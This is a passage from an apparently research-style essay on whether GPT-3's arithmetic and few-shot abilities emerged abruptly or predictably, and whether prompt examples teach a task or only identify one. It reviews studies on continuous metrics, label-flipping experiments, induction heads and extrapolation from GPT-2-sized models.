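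Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection in 2022. They noted that a lack of partial credit could make steady progress look like a jump, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks. They then measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they couldn't use the loss to explain why the scores jumped at a particular model size, or to predict that size.

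Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give the strongest evidence that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. When they plotted scores on 12 tests against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curves. On eight tests, including TriviaQA and Winogrande, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Every model stayed at chance on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2.

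Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave the correct option, and it showed the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. When Schaeffer and colleagues used this score on LaMDA, a Google language model, apparent jumps disappeared. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score did improve before the threshold, but that alone doesn't show progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 but is no better at identifying the answer. Before the threshold, their models did no better than 0.75.

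Once scores rose above chance, they improved gradually as the loss fell further, so these results show a change in slope more than a jump. They also provide little evidence about GPT-3's performance on addition, because Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to exam questions, and their word problems require reasoning as well as arithmetic. The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to GPT-3 either, because loss values depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

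*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trains small models to add numbers, starting from different random seeds, and tests how well they handle longer numbers. It replaces exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which is a continuous measure but still depends on the weakest token. The models still fell into two clusters. If large language models behave the same way, a series with one training run per size could show a jump where an average over many runs would rise gradually. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only once, so nobody knows how much its arithmetic score depended on luck.

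Later reviews mostly reach mixed conclusions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, agrees and adds that researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model. Some of the remaining evidence comes from very small systems, such as those in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), where several continuous measures shifted at the same time.

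### Smooth in hindsight, predictable in advance

A curve can be smooth once all its points are known and still be very hard to extend. The scores on three-digit addition allow a direct test of this, because the formula can be rearranged:

```
−ln(accuracy) = L × (N ÷ c)^α
```

If a single power law holds, the quantity on the left should fall by the same percentage each time the number of parameters doubles. The length of the answer doesn't affect that percentage, so the test doesn't require knowing how many tokens a number has.

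From 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the quantity fell from 6.5 to 4.7, or about 5% per doubling of model size. The loss falls at the same rate under Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size. Extending this trend to 175 billion parameters would have given GPT-3 an accuracy of under 3%, but its actual accuracy was 80.2%. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the quantity nearly halved, to 2.5, and it kept falling at almost that rate per doubling, to 0.22 for GPT-3.

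A forecaster who knew the 13-billion-parameter model's score could have extended the steeper line and predicted 82%, very close to GPT-3's actual score. But that prediction depends on two points, one of which represents only 18 correct answers, and the same method is much less accurate on other tests. For two-digit multiplication, it predicts 12%, but GPT-3 scored 29.2%. For three-digit addition with one example in the prompt, it predicts 95%, but GPT-3 scored 65.5%.

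The bend at 6.7 billion parameters counts against a single power law for this task. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the possibility that the power law itself has breaks, and accept that some abilities may appear abruptly for that reason. But the bend doesn't prove that the models changed abruptly, because Brown and colleagues generated answers by searching for the most probable ones, which adds another threshold. If the right digit's probability rises from 30% to 40% and overtakes the leading wrong digit, an answer can go from almost always wrong to almost always right. The probabilities would show whether this happened, but the published arithmetic results contain only accuracies.

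Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues described this combination of smooth and unpredictable results in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a year before the metric objection. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, and several, including Tom Brown and Kaplan, had helped build GPT-3. Their first example of an abrupt change in a specific ability was three-digit addition. To explain how such changes could occur while the loss fell smoothly, they compared them to the weather, where a season's average temperature is much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text that the loss covers, so performance on it can change quickly with almost no effect on the average loss.

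They gave two other examples. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU below 6 billion parameters, where guessing gives 25%, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little as they grew about a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, but doubling the size to 138 billion raised the share of generated programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%. The metric objection may well apply to both examples, since the scoring was all or nothing. It doesn't refute the claim about prediction, because a developer who knew only the loss and the smaller models' scores would still have failed to predict how large the gains would be.

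Ganguli and colleagues also point out that an ability may go unnoticed until someone tries the right input, and a better metric can't fix that. To forecast GPT-3's ability to add from smaller models, a researcher would have had to think of testing addition and then measure something more sensitive than the share of fully correct answers.

### Forecasting task scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use a more sensitive measure. For tests on which small models score close to zero, such as mathematical word problems and programming tasks, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to the reference answer. It reports this in bits per byte, a form of loss counted per byte of text instead of per token. Across several training strategies and model sizes, the results fell on a single curve when plotted against the loss on held-out text.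 Average accuracy on five easier tests, including LAMBADA and OpenBookQA, also followed a single curve when plotted this way.

A curve like this could have shown the smaller GPT-3 models getting closer to the right answers in arithmetic while their scores stayed below 1%. But to forecast a score of 80%, someone would also have needed to know how the probability of a right answer translates into accuracy, a step Wei and colleagues could not make.

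Averages remain easier to forecast than single tests. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on one common-sense test and on an average of eight tests, using both accuracy and bits per byte. Task results varied much more than the loss. Earlier studies it cites found that averages were more predictable than many individual accuracies, and that bits per byte was often more reliable than accuracy. GPT-3's average and its arithmetic scores fit this pattern.

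The link between loss and scores also depends on the training text, which Du and colleagues kept the same for all their models. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), which compares publicly available models, reports that models trained on different text can get different scores on a task even when they have the same loss on the task's text. It attributes part of the difficulty of predicting scores from loss to small models, whose scores are hard to measure before the threshold. A forecaster in 2020 would have faced both problems, since GPT-3's training text differed from GPT-2's and the smaller models could hardly add.

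Fine-tuning can also weaken the link between loss and task performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines five groups of models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Models with lower loss before fine-tuning usually did better afterwards, but some with similar losses scored differently, and in three of the groups a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse. Few-shot prompting avoids this complication because it involves no fine-tuning.

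*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) finds the same difficulty in models of chemical data, where the loss falls with scale but scores vary widely between tasks. It suggests testing candidate models on a small sample from the task itself. For GPT-3's arithmetic, that would have meant training models with between 13 and 175 billion parameters and testing them on a small sample of arithmetic problems.

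## Whether the examples teach a task or identify one

Brown and colleagues put 50 solved problems in the prompt for each kind of arithmetic. Those problems may have taught GPT-3 how to add, which is task learning. Or GPT-3 may have already learned to add from its training text, and the problems only indicated that the prompt called for addition, which is task recognition. Both raise the score, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

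Brown and colleagues list this question among the limitations of their work and describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to one style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from the prompt. They expected GPT-3's place on the spectrum to vary by task. Translation must be learned in training, because a few sentence pairs don't contain enough French vocabulary. They thought GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt.

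A prompt can also teach one part of a task and identify another. In one informal test, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of five invented words and asked for a sentence using each. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other" and then ate ice cream. All five sentences were at least plausible. The meaning of "screeg" can only have come from the prompt, but illustrating a definition with a sentence is a familiar task, common in dictionaries.

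### Fifty examples of addition

In his May 2020 post, nostalgebraist argued that arithmetic was a poor test of learning from examples. If GPT-3 had learned real addition from its training text, it needed at most a sign that it should add, and "no one who can do this task should need 50 examples of it". The fiftieth example could only rule out bizarre systems that agree with addition 98% of the time. The alternative was that GPT-3 could work out arbitrary formal systems from examples, which he thought would be a remarkable but unlikely ability for a language model.

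He proposed a test using "fake arithmetics", in which symbols such as + have non-standard meanings. If GPT-3 had the general ability, it should do nearly as well on these as on real arithmetic. Its scores should also depend much more on how simple the invented rules are than on how closely they resemble the real ones.

Some commenters replied that the examples did help. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 4.0% with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with 50. If the examples only showed which operation to perform, the first should have given nearly all the benefit. But the examples might also indicate how accurate the text is. People post plenty of wrong sums online, and a page with 50 correct answers looks more like an answer key than a forum thread. GPT-3 could have become more accurate by recognising that kind of page, without learning anything about addition.

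On other tests, extra examples helped less. SuperGLUE is a collection of language tests that includes BoolQ, RTE and WiC. nostalgebraist noted that GPT-3's score on it rose with the first example and then stayed nearly flat, as we would expect if the examples identify a task rather than teach one.

### Better prompts without examples

If examples only identify a task, a well-worded prompt should be able to replace them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* by having two of the smaller GPT-3 models in OpenAI's API, Babbage and Curie, translate French to English. They compared prompts in the GPT-3 paper's style with two of their own. One put the sentence after the label "French:" and ended with the label "English:". The other introduced the translation as the flawless work of a masterful French translator. The table gives BLEU scores.

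| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's style | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's style | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the colon prompt, Curie scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. A single example lowered the score, because the model sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuous story. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that GPT-3 often doesn't learn a task from its examples. They called the main function of few-shot prompting "task location", meaning that the examples help the model identify a task it has already learned.

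Their evidence is less general than this conclusion, because they tested only translation, where Brown and colleagues had already accepted that the skill must come from training. They also couldn't fully reproduce the published results. They took Curie to be the 13-billion-parameter model, for which the GPT-3 paper reports a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, well above anything in the table. Later researchers put Curie at 6.7 billion parameters, which would lower the published score for comparison to 36.4, still about three points above the best prompt without examples. The experiment does show that poor prompts made the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot scores understate what the models could do, which explains part of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores.

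### Unscrambling words

Brown and colleagues designed five types of word puzzle to test whether GPT-3 could learn something new from a prompt. Each type used 10,000 common words, and the few-shot prompt contained 100 solved examples. The table shows the percentage of words that GPT-3 recovered exactly.

| Puzzle | Example | No examples | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
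| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Rotated letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reversed word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues concluded from tests on word puzzles that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because it could rarely do them from an instruction alone and they are too artificial to be common in ordinary text. The puzzles are also hard for a model that reads tokens, because it has to work out which letters each token contains.

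Brown and colleagues also used the symbol puzzle to show that accuracy rose more steeply with the number of examples in larger models. They plotted accuracy with and without a description of the task in words, and the description helped too. If the examples only identified the puzzle, one would expect a clear description to account for most of the improvement and the curves to level off after a few examples. nostalgebraist found this plot more impressive than the one for SuperGLUE, but doubted that one could learn much from it about language understanding in general.

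The case for learning has two weaknesses. First, Brown and colleagues could not confirm that the puzzles were absent from the training data. They searched for overlaps and found mostly trivial ones, such as "kayak = kayak" for reversed words. But the search ignored punctuation, so for the symbol puzzle it flagged ordinary words, and they couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had seen real examples. Second, the web contains a lot of garbled text, and GPT-3 may have learned to read some of it during training.

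Word reversal is also a simple rule, and 100 examples make it obvious to a person, but GPT-3 scored under 1%. The examples apparently couldn't teach the model an operation it was unable to carry out. Tokenization probably explains part of the difference between the two tasks. Symbols between the letters tend to split a word into single characters in the right order, whereas a reversed word is split into arbitrary chunks. GPT-3 may have solved the symbol puzzles by combining spelling knowledge from training with a rule from the prompt, which would place them somewhere between learning a new task and identifying a known one.

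### Random, flipped and invented labels

Researchers can separate the two hypotheses more directly by changing the labels in the examples. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews, and one example labels "A joy to watch" as "positive". The table shows what each hypothesis, in its pure form, predicts when the experimenter changes these labels but scores the model's answers as usual.

| Labels in the examples | "A joy to watch" becomes | Pure recognition predicts | Pure learning predicts |
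|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Random | positive or negative, by coin toss | High accuracy | Guessing |
| Flipped | negative | High accuracy | Far below guessing |
| Invented | foo | Guessing | High accuracy |

For invented labels, the correct answer is whichever new label the examples assign to that kind of review.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using two ways of reading off an answer. With 16 examples per prompt, random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Scores barely rose beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random.

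Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the reviews or questions with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Without labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to set them out. Min and colleagues concluded that the models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning is strictly defined as picking up the link between inputs and labels, though they do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format.

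The averages hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and found that changing the labels from all correct to all wrong lowered accuracy by about 31 points on average. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fell by about 80 points. Its accuracy with wrong labels was therefore 20% at most, so those labels must have been steering its answers. Most of the tasks on which labels had little effect were ones the models could hardly do even with correct labels, so accuracy had little room to fall.

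Random labels can also lower the probability a model assigns to the correct answer without changing its accuracy. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured this probability in newer models. Random labels lowered it in almost every case where the model could do the task. For the largest model they tested, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, the probability of the correct label on film reviews was typically about 40% lower with random labels than with correct ones. The effect grew with the number of examples and tended to be larger in bigger models. Min and colleagues had used only 16 examples in most tests, and their only model with more than 20 billion parameters was GPT-3, which they tested on only six datasets.

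Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to act against what the words normally mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used 16 examples per class and averaged accuracy over several classification tasks. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time. Among Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, the lowest accuracy with flipped labels was 31%. Small models mostly kept answering according to the labels' usual meanings.

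The original GPT-3 fits neither prediction exactly. When every label was flipped, its accuracy fell to about chance, but not below. The examples disrupted the labels' usual meaning without replacing it. Lu and colleagues therefore grouped even the 175-billion-parameter model with the small ones. Their results are good evidence that some later language models can learn a mapping that contradicts their training, but poor evidence that the original GPT-3 could.

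Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) provide the most relevant results for GPT-3 in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, because they separated recognition from learning at four sizes of the original model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested the models on 16 classification datasets. To measure recognition, they gave the models random labels. To measure learning, they removed all wording that described the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers. They reassigned the numbers for every prompt because even "0" was slightly associated with negative reviews.

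With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same at every model size. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, scored about 10 points better than guessing. When arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, small models did poorly and gained little from extra examples, but larger models improved steeply with both size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with arbitrary numbers as with correct labels in plain English. It could apparently learn to use 1 for positive reviews, though it couldn't learn to label them negative.

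The two studies are in some tension. Lu and colleagues also found that invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" reduced large models' accuracy very little, but they did not count GPT-3 among those models. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only 150 questions per dataset, so its exact accuracy is uncertain. The upward trend with size is more certain, because they also found it in two other families of models.

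Pan and colleagues raise the best objection to their own conclusion. A model may connect the pattern in the examples to a concept it acquired in training, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition. GPT-3 had already acquired the concept of a positive review. It had to infer from the examples that sentiment was the relevant property and which number stood for which sentiment, which is much less than learning to judge sentiment. Accuracy with arbitrary numbers as labels also rose more slowly on tasks that require judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the underlying concept is harder.

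Two experiments on other models are less open to this objection. Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 private messages between two of the researchers and asked which of them had written each one. The model did significantly better than guessing, though it could not have learned from its training text how these two people write to each other. Lu and colleagues report that large enough models could sort lists of numbers by an arbitrary linear rule, which is close to the fake arithmetic that nostalgebraist had proposed.

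### Copying with induction heads

Any learning from a prompt has to happen while the model processes the text. The best-studied mechanism for this is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. A transformer's attention is divided into units called heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and passes on information from them. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

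Take the text "Mara Quill opened the door. Mara", and suppose each name is a single token. The model can predict "Quill" in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token at each position. The position of "Quill" now carries the information that "Mara" came just before it.
2. At the second "Mara", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position marked as coming after "Mara", and finds "Quill".
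3. The induction head copies "Quill" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

This works even if nobody called Mara Quill appears in the training data, because the model learned the copying procedure in training and applies it to the content of the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the ability to repeat arbitrary sequences as a simple form of few-shot learning. It also argues that these heads have a broader role in in-context learning, including in large models. If a head can match texts by meaning as well as by exact token, it could find an earlier review that resembles the new one and copy its label, even if the label is "foo".

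The evidence is clearest for small models and simple tasks. The paper studies the mechanism in detail in two-layer models. In larger models, whose parameters are much harder to analyse, it identifies induction heads by their copying behaviour. Since two-layer models also have these heads, this kind of copying doesn't require a model as large as GPT-3.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether current language models depend on induction heads. It gave models artificial token sequences whose structure they had to pick up from the prompt. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.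 Because artificial sequences leave almost nothing to recognise from training, the result can't establish how much induction heads contribute to translation or quiz questions.

### Inferring the task from the prompt

The other main account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means updating the probabilities of several hypotheses as evidence comes in. Xie and colleagues proposed it in a theoretical paper that Pan and colleagues summarise. Each document in the training text has some hidden concept behind it, such as its topic or format. A model that can infer the concept will predict the rest of the document better, so training rewards this inference. In a few-shot prompt, the examples are evidence about which concept applies. The prediction then combines the possible tasks:

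```
probability of an answer =
    sum over all tasks of
    (probability of the task, given the prompt)
    × (probability of the answer, given that task and the prompt)
```

Suppose the odds that a prompt is about sentiment start at 1 to 100, and each example is five times as likely if it is. Three examples raise the odds to 125 to 100, and five raise them to 3,125 to 100, a probability of about 97%. Further examples then hardly matter. This calculation puts numbers on nostalgebraist's argument about addition, and it fits the finding by Min and colleagues that scores barely improved beyond eight examples. It can also explain why random labels often did little harm. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", is strong evidence for the sentiment task even if half the labels are wrong.

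The same formula can describe flipped labels. A task in which "negative" means good would have a very low probability at first, but enough consistent examples could make it the most probable task. The difference between learning a task and recognising it then depends on which tasks count as already known. If a model can assemble new tasks from familiar parts, recognising a new combination is hard to distinguish from learning it.

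Real models don't follow this account exactly. Kossen and colleagues found that when labels contradicted a model's earlier preferences, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new labels. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that gave the new labels any probability above zero should eventually accept them if the examples kept supporting them. Models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt, although order shouldn't matter if every example comes from the same task. Other theorists compare in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training, and have shown that transformers can implement gradient descent in simple settings. Kossen and colleagues reviewed this work in 2023 and found little solid experimental evidence for either theory in actual language models.

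### Better access or a new ability

If GPT-3 only recognised tasks, few-shot prompting gave people better access to skills the model had already learned by predicting text, and the low zero-shot scores would partly reflect bad prompts. The discovery would have been mainly about how to use language models, and someone might have made much of it sooner by trying better prompts on older models. Task recognition is the most likely explanation for the gain in translation, and it probably accounts for much of the gain on other standard tests.

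Learning a task from the prompt would be a different kind of ability from recognizing one, because a user could then get GPT-3 to do something its training text had not prepared it for. The symbol puzzle and the arbitrary labels are the best evidence that GPT-3 could do this to a limited extent. They also suggest that learning improved more with scale than recognition did.

A forecaster who assumed that examples help a model recognize a task would have needed to know which skills a larger model would have and how well examples could bring them out. Forecasting learning would have required a separate trend showing how well models of different sizes pick up unfamiliar rules. The GPT-3 paper plotted an early version of this trend using the symbol puzzle, and Pan and colleagues measured it on standard classification tasks three years later.

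## Whether models of GPT-2's size already had the ability

Radford and colleagues put examples in some of GPT-2's prompts but never measured how much the examples helped. If a test in 2019 had shown that they helped a lot, few-shot learning would count as an elicited ability, one that a model already has and that needs only the right prompt. If they hadn't helped at all, it would count as an acquired ability, one that earlier models lacked. Nobody published such a test at the time, but later tests give a good idea of what it would have shown.

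### A GPT-3 model of GPT-2's size

One of the eight GPT-3 models had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues gave it the same tests as the largest model. It had half as many layers as GPT-2, but the layers were wider, and it could take in twice as much text at once. Training it took about 27 petaflop/s-days, counting six operations per parameter per token, which is in the same range as the "tens" of petaflop/s-days for GPT-2.

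The training text differed more. WebText's 40 gigabytes are roughly 10 billion tokens, so GPT-2 must have trained on them about ten times or more to use that much compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens from a more varied collection, and covered less than half of the text in its two largest sources.

It also did better than GPT-2 wherever the two can be compared, so its results probably overstate what GPT-2 could do. Without solved examples, it scored 65.3 on CoQA against GPT-2's 55, 76.9% on Winograd against 70.7%, and 63.6% on LAMBADA against 52.7% without the filter. On Natural Questions, with examples in both prompts, it scored 9.7% and GPT-2 scored 4.1%.

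The table gives its scores without and with examples, next to those of the two largest models. The change is in brackets. Translation scores are in BLEU and the rest are in per cent.

| Test | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending to a text) | 54.7 → 54.9 (+0.2) | 70.9 → 71.3 (+0.4) | 78.9 → 79.3 (+0.4) |
| LAMBADA | 63.6 → 57.0 (−6.6) | 72.5 → 81.3 (+8.8) | 76.2 → 86.4 (+10.2) |
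| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance test | 44.1 → 40.6 (−3.5) | 52.7 → 53.5 (+0.8) | 53.7 → 65.2 (+11.5) |
| Natural Questions | 4.4 → 9.7 (+5.3) | 7.8 → 21.0 (+13.2) | 14.6 → 29.9 (+15.3) |
| TriviaQA | 19.7 → 32.1 (+12.4) | 41.8 → 57.5 (+15.7) | 64.3 → 71.2 (+6.9) |
| Romanian to English | 3.2 → 29.2 (+26.0) | 20.2 → 37.0 (+16.8) | 19.9 → 39.5 (+19.6) |
| Rotated letters | 0.0 → 14.5 (+14.5) | 2.6 → 27.7 (+25.1) | 3.7 → 37.9 (+34.2) |
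| Two-digit addition | 0.9 → 4.5 (+3.6) | 15.4 → 55.5 (+40.1) | 76.9 → 100 (+23.1) |

Brown and colleagues write that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores "often grows with model capacity". In this table, the gap grows at both steps on LAMBADA, the analogies, Natural Questions and the rotated letters. On TriviaQA and addition it peaks at 13 billion parameters, in the case of addition because GPT-3 had little room left to improve.

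Translation shows the opposite pattern, with the largest gain in the smallest of the three models. The prompt without examples asked for the translation as a question, while the prompt with examples used pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign. One such pair raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 3.2 to 26.3 BLEU, and using 64 pairs instead of one added only 2.9 more. The model could already translate some Romanian, but it failed to do so when prompted with a question.

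The rotated letters are harder to explain this way. The model solved none of these puzzles without examples, 6.5% with one example and 14.5% with 100, so it kept improving well after the first. If GPT-3 learned anything about this puzzle from its prompt, a model of GPT-2's size probably did too, though less. By contrast, 50 solved problems brought the smaller model to just 4.5%.

The SuperGLUE average understates how much the gain from examples depends on model size. The average rises by 10.4, 12.5 and 15.0 points, in order of size, but about six of those points come from WiC in each case. All the models scored zero on WiC without examples, evidently because of the format, and examples only brought them to about chance. Excluding WiC, the gain is roughly 4 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 8 or 9 for GPT-3.

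### GPT-2 with examples in the prompt

Two groups tested GPT-2 in 2021. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave it and several GPT-3 models up to eight examples per prompt to study why few-shot scores vary so much. They found that the models are biased towards answers that occur often in the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in the training text.

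To correct for these biases, Zhao and colleagues replaced the real input with a meaningless one such as "N/A" and recorded the probability of each answer. After two film reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when a neutral model would give it 50%. They then adjusted the probabilities for real inputs:

```
adjusted score = probability of the answer for the real input
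                 ÷ probability of the same answer for "N/A"
```

A review that the model rates 60% positive and 40% negative is now classified as negative, because 0.60 ÷ 0.618 is about 0.97 and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 is about 1.05. This table shows the results averaged over six classification tests.

| | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-2, eight | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 48.0 | 52.4 | 45.5 | 71.4 |
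| Adjusted | 50.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

Without the adjustment, eight examples raised GPT-2's average by 4.4 points and GPT-3's by 25.9. A researcher in 2019 would have seen the 4.4-point gain and might well have dropped the idea. The adjustment, which needs no further training, raises GPT-2's eight-example score by almost 9 points, so some of what looked like missing ability was bias. Even with the adjustment, though, examples helped GPT-3 more. GPT-2's adjusted gain was 10.5 points, but much of that came from CB, where its adjusted score without examples was oddly low, at 17.9%. On the other five tests, GPT-2 gained an average of only about 3.5 points, compared with about 15 for GPT-3.

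GPT-2 did much better at extracting information. In one task, the model was given a sentence such as "what 1967 mike nichols film features dustin hoffman" and a label asking for the director, and had to output exactly "mike nichols". GPT-2 got 29.3% of these right with no examples and 77.1% with eight, while the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 77.8% with eight. When the task was to extract the day of departure from flight enquiries, eight examples raised GPT-2's score from 1.0% to 81.8%, compared with 98.8% for the larger model. These tasks mostly require a model to identify which part of the sentence to copy, and the examples make that clear. Few-shot prompting would already have worked very well on them in 2019.

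### The order of four examples

A tester's conclusion would also have depended on the order in which they happened to put the examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all four sizes of GPT-2 and two GPT-3 models on 11 classification tasks. For most tasks they put four examples in the prompt and tried all 24 possible orders. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, GPT-2 labelled more than 90% correctly with some orders, close to the accuracy of systems fine-tuned on over 60,000 examples. With other orders of the same four reviews, it did no better than guessing.

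Example orders that worked well with one model didn't carry over to others. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the full GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. In most of the failures, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Two people who each tried a single prompt in 2019 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about GPT-2.

Larger models vary less on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation was 10.8 points for GPT-2 and 0.6 for GPT-3, although GPT-3 still varied by 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. When *Order Matters* (2025) varied the order or choice of examples given to GPT-5 Nano, it still measured standard deviations of roughly 1 to 6 points, depending on the dataset.

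### What a forecaster could have made of it

Lu and colleagues tested the four model sizes that OpenAI had in February 2019, so their scores can substitute for the missing experiment. Averaged over the 11 tasks and all the example orders, accuracy was 51.9%, 50.7%, 57.5% and 61.8% from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. If accuracy kept rising by the same amount per doubling of parameters as it did on average between the smallest and largest GPT-2, a model of GPT-3's size would average 80%, and GPT-3 actually averaged 81%.

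That forecast is remarkably good, but partly by luck, because large errors on individual tasks cancel out. On MR, another collection of film reviews, GPT-2's scores hardly rise with model size, so the line predicts 60%, but GPT-3 scored 94.6%. On DBPedia, which asks for the topic of an encyclopedia entry, the line predicts a score well above 100%.

The four smallest GPT-3 models are almost the same sizes as the GPT-2 series, so a similar exercise is possible with a wider range of tests. The table shows a straight-line extrapolation from the few-shot scores of the smallest and largest of those four.

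| Test | 125M | 1.3B | Forecast for 175B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.7 | 9.7 | 26 | 29.9 |
| Rotated letters | 4.6 | 14.5 | 35 | 37.9 |
| Winogrande | 51.3 | 59.1 | 75 | 77.7 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 32.1 | 85 | 71.2 |
| RTE | 52.3 | 50.9 | 48 | 72.9 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 0.1 | 4.2 | 13 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |

The forecast for Natural Questions is within four points of GPT-3's score, whereas the forecast from GPT-2's published scores was about 10%. Some of the improvement comes from different training text, so an experiment on the real GPT-2 would probably have given a less accurate forecast. A forecaster would also have had a usable trend for the rotated-letters puzzle, which GPT-2's paper did not include. The same method would have completely missed the results on RTE, the symbol puzzle and arithmetic.

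A systematic test in 2019 could therefore have shown that examples help and that a much larger model would reach respectable few-shot scores on average. It would not have predicted the results that surprised people most. Even forecasting the average scores would have required fitting a line over fewer than four doublings of model size and extending it by another seven.

### Equal benefit, unequal scores

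Small models clearly make some use of earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures how much lower a model's loss is on tokens late in a text than on tokens early in it, and finds that the difference is similar in small and large models. This seems hard to reconcile with the results on Natural Questions, where examples added 5 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 15 for GPT-3.

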